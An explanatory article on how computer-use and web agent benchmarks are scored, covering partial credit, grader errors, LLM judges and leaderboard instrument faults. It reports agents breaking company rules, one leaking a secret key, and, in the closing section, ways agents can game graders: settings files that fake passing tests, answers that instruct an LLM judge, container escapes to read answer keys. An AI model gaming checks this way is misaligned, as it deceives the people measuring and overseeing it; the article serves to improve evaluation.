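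*OSWorld 2.0* also classifies stretches of the agents' activity by type. Checking results made up 9.8% of these stretches. Error recovery and repair combined made up less than 7% for every model, and only about 5% for Opus 4.7.

XLANG Lab expects large gains from agents that monitor and repair their own work more. A low share of repair is a problem only when mistakes remain, and the tested agents left many. Sometimes they noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway. Allowing more steps would probably not have helped in those cases, because the agent already had the information it needed and failed to act on it.

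### Newer scores and partial credit

Scores have risen quickly since June. The table comes from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard hosted by Snorkel AI, a data company that worked on the benchmark. The last column is calculated from the other two. A completed task earns full credit, so if *B* is the share of tasks completed and *P* is the partial score, the remaining tasks earned an average of (*P* − *B*)/(1 − *B*).

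| Agent | Tasks completed | Partial score | Average credit on uncompleted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | 60% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 (second entry) | 31.4% | 68.3% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% |

The best completion rate has more than doubled, but its exact value is doubtful. The two Opus 5 entries differ by 13 percentage points despite having the same effort setting, with no explanation on the leaderboard. The higher figure, 44.33%, can't come from a single run of all 108 tasks, because 47 completions would give 43.5% and 48 would give 44.4%. Either some tasks are missing or the figure combines several runs.

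Steel.dev adds that the benchmark's June and August releases differ in tasks and grading. It also lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% completion and 77.9% partial, but Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for that run. The leaderboard has no entries yet for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

The 72.6% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra is a partial-credit score on a subset of tasks that work offline. It isn't comparable to the percentages on the original OSWorld, where a run usually passes or fails outright. Agents with partial-credit scores between 68% and 74% completed only 28–39% of the tasks.

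Requiring full completion can be too harsh. An agent that forgot a single attachment gets the same zero as one that never opened the expense form. Long lists of checks also magnify grading errors. If each of 27 independent checks wrongly rejected correct work 1% of the time, perfect work would fail 24% of the time. Two people completed every workflow before its release, which shows that the tasks are possible, but not how often an ordinary professional would pass every checkpoint on the first attempt.

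However, forgotten attachments don't explain most of the failures. Opus 4.8 averaged only 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't complete. Some of those must have been nearly complete, but many were far from it.

Partial credit errs in the other direction. An expense claim with the right dates, the right account codes and the wrong amount might score 90%, and the accounts department would still reject it. The user also has to find the error, which could take nearly as long as preparing the claim. Partial scores can hide differences in finished work too. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were almost level on partial credit, at 49.5% and 48.9%, but Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks to GPT-5.5's 13.0%. (That gap is only five or six tasks, so it may be luck.)

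Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because it separates them better, while Epoch AI charts full completion. Full completion is the better guide for anyone who plans to leave an agent alone with a job. Partial credit is more useful to developers tracking whether a weak agent is improving, and to users who will review the work and can easily spot errors. Publishing both takes no extra effort, but OpenAI gave only the partial score when it launched GPT-5.6 Sol.

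### Changed requests and unannounced changes

OSWorld 2.0 mixes many difficulties in each task and has few examples of some. Benchmarks built around one ability can measure it more precisely.

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on InterruptBench, a set of 165 WebArena tasks in which the user interrupts. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each request as an opening message and a later one that adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a condition. By default, the later message arrives 60% of the way through the actions the agent took when nobody interrupted. The two messages together mean the same as the original request, so WebArena's graders still work.

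When the user interrupted to add a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 55% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 44% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 38%. Three open-weight models succeeded on 23% to 30%. Most successes came within about ten actions of the interruption.

Zou and colleagues compare these results with runs in which the second message never arrives. Opus 4.5 went from 22 successes to 91, and the interruption spoiled only one task that it had otherwise completed. So it did use the new information. (The 22 successes are odd, because every second message was supposed to be essential. Either some weren't, or the agent got lucky.)

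This comparison doesn't show how much interruptions hurt performance. Measuring that would require the same agents to attempt the tasks with the complete request from the start. Opus 4.5 failed 45% of the tasks, and it would presumably have failed some of them without an interruption. The interruptions are also fairly easy to handle, because they don't invalidate what the agent has already done. It would be a harder test if the user mentioned Tuesday after the agent had booked Monday.

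InterruptBench gives the new information directly to the agent, but at work a record often changes without anyone announcing it. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) had agents book a clinic appointment. After the agent opened the page with the session's location, the software changed the location in the clinic's records. The agent could still see the new location by returning to that page.

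Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 tasks when the booking form gave no hint of the change. With a reminder to check and a link to the page, it succeeded in 2 of 16. When the form displayed the current location, it succeeded in 15. Sixteen tasks is a small sample, but the jump from 2 to 15 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Opus 5 did much better in a second experiment, where the limit on an insurance policy changed before the agent approved a claim. It went back to check the policy without a reminder and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one right, but it got nine right when the approval page displayed the current policy.

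Whether an agent notices changes therefore depends partly on the task. Opus 5 checked the source in one office task and almost never in another. Better software can also make up for the weakness, since a booking form that displays the current location leaves the agent little to remember. Companies can make this kind of improvement to software they control, but an agent on somebody else's website has to use the form as it is.

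### Disturbed websites and desktops

Changed facts are one kind of surprise, and misbehaving software is another. For *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites with 149 tasks and ran eight models on the normal sites and on six disturbed versions. Code checks several milestones in each task. Averaging the eight models' results gives:

| Version of the site | Milestones passed | Fall from normal, in points |
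|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.9% | – |
| Cluttered page code, with hidden decoys | 49.9% | 4.0 |
| 35% chance that an action fails | 46.2% | 7.7 |
| Distorted layout | 45.8% | 8.1 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 10.9 |
| Some buttons need a double click, with a notice | 31.3% | 22.6 |
| Some buttons need a double click, without a notice | 26.2% | 27.7 |

The graduate students who provided the human baseline passed every milestone on every version. On the normal sites they needed seven steps on average, while the models took 49 to 80.

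Scores fell most when pages required a double click, the least realistic disturbance. Very few websites require one, so an agent that never tries it would rarely fail as a result. The version with a notice is more worrying, because the agents had instructions on the page and still lost 22.6 points. Pop-ups and failed actions are common on real sites, and they lowered scores by around ten points. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

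The models also missed nearly half the milestones on clean sites that people found trivial, so the disturbances could cause fewer additional failures. A fall of eight points from 54% is proportionally larger than the same fall from 90%.

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for desktops. It applied nine everyday disturbances to each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, giving 3,321 combinations. The disturbances include pop-ups, a changed screen resolution, an accidental mouse click, a minimised window and a lost network connection.

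UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained for computer use, clicked on pop-ups that weren't covering anything it needed. After an accidental click opened a menu, it switched to the menu and abandoned the file it had been creating. Without a network connection, it kept repeating actions that couldn't work.

Sun and colleagues score a run by whether the computer ends up in the state the original task required. This makes sense for a pop-up, which a competent agent can ignore or close. It makes less sense when a login screen requires a password the agent doesn't have, because the best response is then to stop and tell the user, which receives no credit.

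### Finishing a task without breaking rules

WebArena's forum grader would pass an agent that also edited an unrelated page. An employer would care about that edit and might have forbidden it. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents obey such rules. Its 375 tasks take place on two of WebArena's sites and in a program for managing customer records. They come with 3,057 rules in total, which the agent can read at every step.

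One rule requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before deleting a customer's record. Another requires it to keep new code repositories private even if the user asks for a public one, because company policy overrides the user's request. The main measure, completion under policy, counts a task only if the agent finished it and broke no rule.

| Agent | Completed | Completed without breaking a rule |
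|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 33.8% | 20.0% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26.0% | 15.0% |
| WebVoyager's original agent | 12.8% | 10.3% |

On average, about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. All three agents ran on GPT-4o, so the figures describe an old model. They are also inflated by pass@3 scoring, which requires only one success in three attempts. However, the check for user consent compares the agent's message with a required text, so an agent that asked in its own words might fail it.

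Completion under policy, the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule, fell from 18.2% for tasks with one rule to 7.1% for those with more than five, while completion regardless of rules hardly changed. Levy and colleagues take this as support for their view that agents can't reason about several constraints at once. A simpler explanation is that more rules give agents more chances to break one, and agents may follow each rule just as well when there are many. If agents complete 24.3% of tasks and obey a single rule in about 75% of those, five independent rules would leave 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the completions free of violations. The predicted score would then be 5.7%, slightly below the measured 7.1%.

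For a company with dozens of policies, the violations add up either way, but their cause affects the remedy. If agents broke rules because they had too many to follow at once, developers could give them fewer at a time. But if each rule carries its own risk of being broken, agents have to become more reliable on every one.

Agents on OSWorld 2.0 caused damage that nobody had explicitly forbidden. One uploaded a project to a code-hosting site along with a file with a secret access key in it. Another saw that the computer had about 398 MB of free space, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk. XLANG Lab checks for such side effects in a separate safety report that doesn't affect the task score, so an agent could leak the key and still get full marks for the upload.

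### Succeeding every time

An agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time. A single run per task gives a fair estimate of the average success rate, but doesn't show whether the agent always fails the same tasks or fails different ones each time. The customer service benchmark τ-bench distinguishes these cases with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task.

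With *p*ᵢ again standing for the chance of success on task *i* in a single attempt, and *N* for the number of tasks,

pass^k = (1/*N*) × Σ *p*ᵢᵏ.

Two agents can both score 80% even if one has an 80% chance of succeeding on every task and the other always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| Successes required in a row | Agent with an 80% chance on every task | Agent that always passes the same 80% of tasks |
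|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 80% |
| 4 | 41% | 80% |
| 8 | 17% | 80% |

The second agent is much easier to use, because after a few trials its owner knows which jobs to give it. The first will sooner or later fail at any job it is given repeatedly, so the owner has to check all of its work. To have a 90% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, the first agent would need a 98.7% chance of succeeding on each attempt.

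Testers can estimate pass^k by running each task *k* or more times and calculating the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 runs, 28 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is about 62%.

On ST-WebAgentBench, AgentWorkflowMemory completed 33.8% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, but it completed only 5.0% in all three attempts without breaking a rule.

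Pass^k is too strict for some jobs. If an agent drafts eight replies a day and its user reads each one before sending it, one bad draft is a small nuisance.

Repeated runs are also expensive on long tasks. Opus 4.8's best result on OSWorld 2.0 cost about $72 per task, so running all 108 tasks eight times would cost roughly $62,500. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5 five times on the benchmark, but Steel.dev lists only the average partial score, 70.6%, so readers can't tell whether the agent succeeded on the same tasks each time.

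## Wrong verdicts on honest work

A grader can make mistakes even when the agent is simply trying to do the job. In a false fail, the grader rejects work that the agent did correctly. In a false pass, it accepts work that the agent left undone or got wrong. Running a task eight times can expose an unreliable agent, but it doesn't expose these grading errors, because a grader that rejects a correct answer will usually reject it all eight times.

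### How string checks, state checks and LLM judges err

String checks compare characters, so they can reject a correct answer because of its wording. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes correct answers that WebArena's graders rejected for including harmless extra text, or for listing items in a different order when the task hadn't specified an order.

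A looser string check passes any answer that contains the required text, so it can pass wrong answers. If the right answer is "Alice", "not Alice" would pass, and so would an agent that hedged by naming three people, including Alice. According to *Surfer 2* (2025), WebArena uses this looser check on 176 tasks and an exact match on only 45.

State checks examine what the agent left behind, such as a file or a setting. They give wrong verdicts when the developer checks too little or too much. Epoch AI found both mistakes in OSWorld. In one task, a user whose spreadsheet is at 260% zoom asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". The grader checks only that the zoom level has fallen, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes. For a stricter check, someone would have to decide how much "a little bit" is, and the check would then fail agents that chose a slightly different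 but sensible level.

In another task, the user asks to see rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, sorted by number of seats. The user doesn't mention a time of day, but the grader requires noon on both days, so an agent that finds the right cars with a 10 a.m. pick-up fails.

Sometimes the answer key is wrong. One OSWorld task asks for a middle price from a table. Epoch AI calculated 25.27, but the reference file has 24.93. In other tasks, the user only asks for advice. In one, the user complains that Chrome always opens a certain website and asks what to do about it. An explanation would answer that question, but OSWorld expects the agent to take action.

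LLM judges can handle unexpected wording, but they make other mistakes. ddkang points out that the judge on WebArena failed at simple addition when it accepted "45 + 8 minutes" for a reference answer of 63 minutes. Judges also often work from incomplete evidence. A judge that sees only screenshots may see just part of a terminal window's contents and have to guess the rest, whereas code can read the finished file directly.

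### An audit of 150 failed runs

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, to find out how often graders reject good work. Of these, 57 were runs by three agents on OSWorld-Verified, spread across its programs. The other 93 were spread across the agents in *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of 1,302 web-agent runs labelled by experts. The team used eight more runs only to test its labelling instructions.

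Each run got one of four labels:

- Genuine failure: the agent did not complete the task.
- False fail: the agent completed the task but the grader rejected the result.
- Broken task: the agent could not have succeeded, for example because the website was down or the answer key was out of date.
- Unclear: the published record doesn't settle the question.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet independently labelled all 150 runs, using the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 runs without seeing the models' labels. These were the 74 runs where the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure, and 30 where they had agreed. If the two groups agreed on a label, it stood; otherwise, a majority vote decided. The remaining 46 runs kept the label that both models had chosen.

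| Benchmark | Runs | False fails | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts | Genuine failures | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% | 47 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% | 18 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% | 18 | 2 |
| WorkArena (office software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 23 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (questions on the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% | 16 | 2 |
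| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% | 122 | 5 |

Overall, 15.3% of the fail verdicts were wrong (10.7% were false fails and 4.7% came from broken tasks). With 150 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is 10.4% to 22.0%.

The errors varied with the type of grader. WebArena's string checks rejected acceptable answers. In one run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book among a forum's top ten posts about books, but the grader marked it as a failure. OSWorld's state checks rejected valid solutions that the developers hadn't anticipated. The OSWorld runs used the version that XLANG Lab had repaired in 2025, so the repair evidently left a fair number of such errors. OSWorld also had a task about battery percentage that nobody could complete, because the virtual machine has no battery.

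AssistantBench had no false fails, but its agents ran into search engine errors and CAPTCHAs. One agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo, switched to Google and ran into a CAPTCHA. WorkArena, whose graders check specific records and fields in a company's software, had no detected errors.

The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. Five wrong verdicts in 23 WebArena runs are consistent with a true rate of about 10% to 42%, and none in 24 WorkArena runs is consistent with a rate of up to 14%.

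Dong and colleagues also looked for the earliest mistake that caused each of the 122 genuine failures. In 48 runs (39%), the agent failed to check or respond to what had happened. In most of these, it kept repeating an action that had no effect. One WorkArena agent, for example, clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results". Another 43 runs (35%) failed because of planning mistakes, such as ignoring part of the instructions. In only 17 (14%) did the agent carry out a reasonable plan badly, for instance by clicking the wrong button. The other 14 were ambiguous or didn't fit any category.

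Gan and colleagues found something similar in 102 failed runs by GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. The most common cause, at 31%, was scrolling up and down without learning anything new. Better clicking would not have prevented most of the failures in either study.

The people and models in the audit often disagreed, though. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers, and is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The two models' verdicts had a kappa of 0.71 across all 150 runs. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, kappa was 0.59 between the two human groups and only 0.19 to 0.32 between a human group and a model. These 104 include every run on which the models disagreed, so agreement on ordinary runs would be higher. On the causes of failure, kappa between the models was 0.41, so the split between planning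 and feedback mistakes is approximate.

The headline figure also depends on the labeller. On the same 104 runs, Claude Sonnet judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, compared with 13.5% for both GPT-5.5 and one human group, and 20.2% for the other human group. The published confidence interval accounts for chance in which runs were sampled, but not for disagreement between labellers. Both models also detected fewer false fails without the screenshots. GPT-5.5 found 8 instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

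The audit's biggest limitation is that it covered only failures. It shows that some agents deserved more passes than they got, but a benchmark could have just as many false passes, which Dong and colleagues had no way of detecting. The 15.3% therefore doesn't show that scores are too low overall.

### How wrong verdicts change a score

The formula from the first section gives the effect on a score. Here *s* is the share of tasks that the agent really completes, *m* the share of those successes that the grader misses, and *f* the share of undone tasks that it passes:

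observed score = *s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*f*.

Suppose the grader misses 10% of successes and passes 5% of undone tasks:

| True success rate | Observed score | Share of recorded failures that are false fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 3% |
| 60% | 56% | 14% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 49% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

The same grader slightly raises a weak agent's score and lowers a strong agent's by 8.5 points. A weak agent leaves many tasks undone, which gives the grader many chances to award a false pass. A strong agent leaves few undone, so false passes hardly offset the successes that the grader wrongly fails. Even a perfect agent would score only 90%. When an agent actually completes 90% of its tasks, nearly half of its recorded failures are the grader's mistakes, and a developer who studied them to improve the agent would waste about half the effort.

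These errors also matter more near the top, where agents' scores are so close together. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Stricter tests rejected 10.8% to 23.2% of each top-30 agent's passing solutions, with a median of 17.7%. Neighbouring agents are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, and the stricter tests reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had different scores. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, which suggests that the order was mostly noise to begin with. The paper also found no significant difference between neighbours near the top of OSWorld-Verified, among the seven of its top ten agents that had per-task results.

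The audit's 15.3% is the share of *recorded failures* that were wrong, so it can't be used as *m*, which is the share of *real successes* that the grader missed. In the table above, *m* is 10% in every row, yet the share of recorded failures that were wrong ranges from 3% to 100%. The 15.3% also includes broken tasks, which don't count toward *m* because no agent completed them, so the relevant figure from the audit is 10.7%.

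Converting that figure into *m* requires the agent's score. If an agent scores 30% and 10.7% of its recorded failures are false, the grader wrongly failed the agent on 7.5% of all tasks. If there are no false passes, the agent's true success rate is 37.5% and *m* is 20%. For an agent that scores 80%, the same 10.7% gives an *m* of less than 3%.

Gan and colleagues estimated this directly by running GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite in four setups, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without written guidance on similar tasks. Reviewers then checked every failed run and changed a verdict only if the website's records, the screenshots or the agent's answer showed that the agent had met the request. In one run, the agent entered the right dates for a sales report but never ran the report, so the reviewers kept the failing verdict.

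The review added 9 to 14 successes per setup, raising success rates by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. WebArena's graders had missed between 15.5% and 24.6% of the successes in each setup's corrected count. Across the four setups combined, about 10% of the recorded failures were actually successes, almost the same as Dong and colleagues' 10.7%, but *m*, the share of successes that the graders missed, was about 20%.

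The corrections also changed some comparisons. When GPT-5.5 worked without written guidance, raising its limit from 15 to 25 steps seemed to make it worse, as its passes fell from 49 to 43. The corrected totals were 58 and 57, so most of the apparent decline came from the grader's errors. Gan and colleagues warn against comparing the two limits directly, and each setup had only one run per task.

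*AgentRewardBench* gives a much higher estimate of *m*. Across its five web benchmarks, the official code-based graders passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful, which would put *m* at 44%. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the passes that the graders gave. But some of the expert labels may be too generous. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues rechecked 30 of the runs that experts had labelled successes and concluded that eight were failures (*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, 2026). If that is typical, the graders were right to reject some of the runs that the experts considered successful, and *m* is below 44%.

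### Repairing WebArena's graders

*WebArena Verified* is the most thorough repair of WebArena. Its developers reviewed all 812 tasks, clarified vague instructions and corrected faulty checks. They also removed the LLM judge and the loose string check. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* explains the new system using the task of counting successful orders in each month from January to May 2023.

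The agent now has to answer in a fixed format, stating whether it was retrieving information, changing something or opening a page, and whether it succeeded. It lists any data separately, so the grader doesn't have to search a paragraph for the answer. The software converts months, dates, currencies and other common types of data to a standard form before comparing them with the reference, so "Jan" and "January" both count. For impossible tasks, the agent chooses a specific reason, such as missing information or lack of permission, instead of a blanket "N/A".

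For actions on a website, the grader checks a log of the requests the browser sent to the server. The grade doesn't depend on where a button or box is on the page, and testers can regrade an old run without setting up the websites.

The repair removes some false passes too. In the original benchmark, an agent could pass some data-retrieval tasks just by opening the right page. The new grader also requires the agent to report that it was retrieving data. *WebArena Verified* reports that false fails fell by about 11% for the one baseline agent tested.

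The new checks can reject good work as well. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent called Baya that can use a website's programming interface instead of its pages. Baya can create the forum post that a task asks for, but it doesn't send the browser request that WebArena Verified checks for, so the grader wouldn't count the post. For some tasks, Baya's developers went back to WebArena's older outcome checks but kept the clearer instructions. An agent that finds the right data but describes its work with the wrong label would presumably fail too. WebArena Verified grades more consistently when agents use a browser and follow the format, but it assumes more about how an agent works.

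Repairs also create new versions that readers can confuse. *WebArena Verified* describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, while ServiceNow's documentation lists 258. *Surfer 2* describes a separate repair, in which a web agent's developers corrected 71 WebArena tasks by hand and replaced the string checks with LLM judges. Even if all the corrections are justified, the resulting score isn't comparable with one from the original graders or from WebArena Verified. Developers who correct a benchmark while testing their own agent also have more reason to notice false fails than false passes.

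### How often LLM judges agree with people

WebVoyager's own LLM judge receives the agent's final answer and screenshots of the run. In the developers' original test on 300 tasks, a version using GPT-4V agreed with people 85.3% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

One weakness of this design is that the judge may accept a false final answer, such as a claim that the agent applied a price filter when it didn't. Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge for Online-Mind2Web to avoid this. It lists the task's requirements, then rates each screenshot for relevance. It reaches a verdict from the most relevant screenshots and the list of actions, without seeing the final answer. Rosset and colleagues report that WebJudge, running on OpenAI's o4-mini, agreed with people 85.7% of the time, against 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge in the same setting.

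We can't work out *m* or *f* from the 86% agreement alone. A judge could make all its errors by passing failed runs, and *AgentRewardBench* suggests that this is the bigger danger. It tested 12 LLM judges, and none had a precision above 70%, meaning that at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures according to the experts. Code-based graders were usually right when they passed a run, but they failed many successful runs.

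Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the company Browserbase, later built a more elaborate judge called the Universal Verifier. It works in several stages:

1. It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run. This stops the judge from inventing criteria to fit what the agent happened to do.
2. It rates every screenshot against every criterion and selects the most relevant ones for each. WebJudge selects one set of screenshots for the whole task, which can omit evidence about a single requirement.
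3. It scores the run with and without the screenshots, to catch agents that claim something the screen doesn't support.
4. It searches for unrequested actions, such as buying a warranty along with a product.
5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The verifier also gives a separate score for how well the agent worked. If an agent finds the right product but can't log in because it has no password, it can get full marks for its work and still fail the task.

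In Rosset and colleagues' collection of human-labelled runs, WebVoyager's judge passed at least 45% of the failed runs and WebJudge passed at least 22%. Their Universal Verifier passed 1% to 8%, and agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other. It runs on a newer model (GPT-5.2) than WebJudge (o4-mini) or WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o), but Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to its design. They developed it over 32 experiments by comparing its verdicts with human labels, so it may do worse on runs unlike the ones they had.

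These percentages directly estimate *f*, and they are large enough to change the meaning of a score. Human graders gave OpenAI's Operator 68.6% on a revised version of WebVoyager. If a judge passed 45% of the failures and missed no successes, that agent would appear to score 83%, close to the 87% that OpenAI reported on the original benchmark with GPT-4o as the judge. A lenient judge could therefore account for most of the gap between 68.6% and 87%. False passes may not be the real explanation, though, because the tasks were different and OpenAI's judge may have been more accurate.

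LLM judges can also be far too strict. *PROBE* (2026) tested a judge that decides whether agents have broken a policy. People found violations in 20% of 207 cases, while the judge found them in 77%. It wrongly flagged 121 of the 165 cases in which people saw no violation, and missed only 4 of the 42 violations people found. The human labellers disagreed about only one case, so the task wasn't especially ambiguous.

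When a grader can read the finished state, ordinary code usually grades more accurately than an LLM judge. *OpenComputer* compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 desktop runs. The code agreed with people on 113 runs and the LLM judge on 95, although both used the same list of requirements. Their agreement rates were closer on individual requirements, at 97.3% and 92.2%, but one mistake can reverse the verdict on the whole task.

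Judges do much better when they only have to compare a short answer with a reference. In *TimeWarp*, a GPT-5.1 judge and string-checking code agreed on 99.87% of the web runs tested. Both graders are automatic, so their agreement doesn't rule out shared mistakes.

People disagree about whether an agent has completed a task, so even a perfect judge would not agree with everyone. Two of *AgentRewardBench*'s experts agreed 89.3% of the time. If a user asks for a restaurant booking through Resy and the agent books the same table through OpenTable, some people would call the task done and others wouldn't. The Universal Verifier normally accepts the switch because the user mainly wanted the table. Developers need to publish conventions like this, because a stricter one could lower every agent's score without making the grading less accurate.

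### Runs that the grader never saw

A benchmark score can be misleading even when the grader is accurate, if the grader doesn't run. This happened on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests the same models in different harnesses. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined HAL's results for the airline part of τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. The figures below cover the 41 of 50 tasks in which the reference solution reads or changes the airline's database.

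HAL's two main harnesses were Tool-Calling, which was written for τ-bench, and the Generalist, which works on many benchmarks. Across nine models, the Generalist scored 13 points lower. A reader would naturally conclude that a general-purpose harness is much worse on τ-bench than a specialised one.

The real cause was how conversations ended. τ-bench grades a conversation only after the agent uses a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human colleague, or after the simulated customer sends a special closing message. The Generalist usually finished its work, sent the customer one last message and exited. The customer often didn't send the closing message, so the grader never ran, and HAL recorded a zero. The grader ran on 98% of the Tool-Calling conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's.

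Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in a copy of the airline's database and applied τ-bench's rule to the conversations the benchmark had skipped. The Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43%, and the overall gap between the two harnesses disappeared. The Generalist still trailed on seven of the nine models, mostly by small margins, and led clearly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Not all of the extra passes are evidence of good work, either. Most came from tasks that only required the agent to look something up, and τ-bench passes those whenever the database is unchanged. The same weakness let a do-nothing agent pass 38% of the airline tasks. Tasks that require a database change are better evidence, and on those the Generalist's score rose from 28% to 33%. Liu found 23 ungraded conversations in which the agent had made the required change but still got a zero.

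Liu found three other errors that produced believable numbers and no warning:

- **Doubled costs.** HAL's software recorded some model calls twice, once for the call itself and once for the code around it, then added both to the bill. About half of the runs with logs had exactly double their real cost, while many others were correct. One run listed at $149.98 had really cost $74.99.
- **The grader's actions in the agent's record.** To find the correct final state, τ-bench's grader carries out the reference solution, and HAL saved those steps as the agent's own. They appear in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of them the agent had used no tools at all, but the record shows the complete correct solution.
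- **Changed grading code.** The maintainers of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, let testers grade old runs again with new code. A correct and announced repair to its banking tasks moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. On the telephone-support tasks, the software misidentified four files and rebuilt the environment without some of the tools that the runs had used. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points.

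The second error is a particular risk for anyone who studies trajectories to learn how agents work or trains a model on them. A researcher could credit an agent with steps that the grader took.

HAL's maintainers reproduced all three errors on their leaderboard and added warnings within five weeks of Liu's report. They now describe the Generalist's scores as a lower bound. As of early November 2026, they had not changed the scores or costs, so anyone who copies a number without its warning will still have the wrong figure.

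Liu recommends publishing the share of runs that reached the grader next to each score. Readers who saw "30%, with 51% graded" would have questioned the result immediately. The software can also stop when a check breaks down, as *TimeWarp*'s does, instead of recording a zero. For runs that still can't be graded, *AGIBenchmark* (2026) calculates one score that counts them all as failures and another that counts them all as successes. None of its 1,080 runs needed this, but on HAL the method would have given the Generalist a range from 30% to about 79%, which includes every Tool-Calling score above 30%.

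## Graders that can be made to pass undone work

A grader is gameable if its result depends on anything, other than the finished work, that the agent can read or change, such as the answer key or the record of which tests passed. The agent can then pass deliberately without doing the task, whereas a lenient check may pass wrong work by accident.

### The trust boundary

In security engineering, a "trust boundary" separates the parts of a system that an attacker might control from the parts that others rely on. In a benchmark, the agent controls its workspace and whatever it leaves there. The grader relies on the answer key, the checking code, the programs that run that code and the results they record. Only the finished work should pass from the agent's side to the grader's.

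The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified can also pass work that an agent hasn't done. It gives agents real bugs from open-source projects, then runs each project's tests in the same container as the agent's changes. (A container is an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer.) The benchmark first restores the test files that the task names, but it keeps other files the agent added. These can include settings files that the testing program loads automatically and that can change the results it reports. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that a nine-line settings file could make almost every task pass, even though the tests were sound and the bugs were still there.

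*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) argues that a cybersecurity benchmark's environment must be more secure than the systems it asks agents to attack, because agents can use the skills being tested to cheat. For example, an agent looking for a flaw in a well-checked cryptographic library may find it easier to break out of its container and read the answer.

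### Eight kinds of design fault

Wang and colleagues, at Berkeley, reviewed reported cases of agents gaming benchmarks and sorted the causes into eight classes:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent and grader share an environment | Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, runs its tests in the container where the agent has just been working |
| The agent can reach the answers | MLE-bench splits public competition data the same way every time, so an agent with the original data can reconstruct the hidden answers |
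| The grader runs the agent's text as code | OSWorld's grader read a desktop setting from the virtual machine and ran its value as Python on the tester's own computer |
| The agent's answer can instruct an LLM judge | WebArena put the answer into the judge's prompt with nothing to separate it from the grading instructions |
| String checks are too loose | WebArena could pass an answer that listed hundreds of numbers if one of them was right |
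| The grading logic has gaps | Terminal-Bench passed a run that produced no test results, because no test had failed |
| The grader trusts records the agent can write | FrontierSWE, a set of very long coding tasks, read the score from a file in a folder open to the agent |
| The agent has permissions it doesn't need | AgentBench gave one of its environments control over all the containers on the tester's machine |

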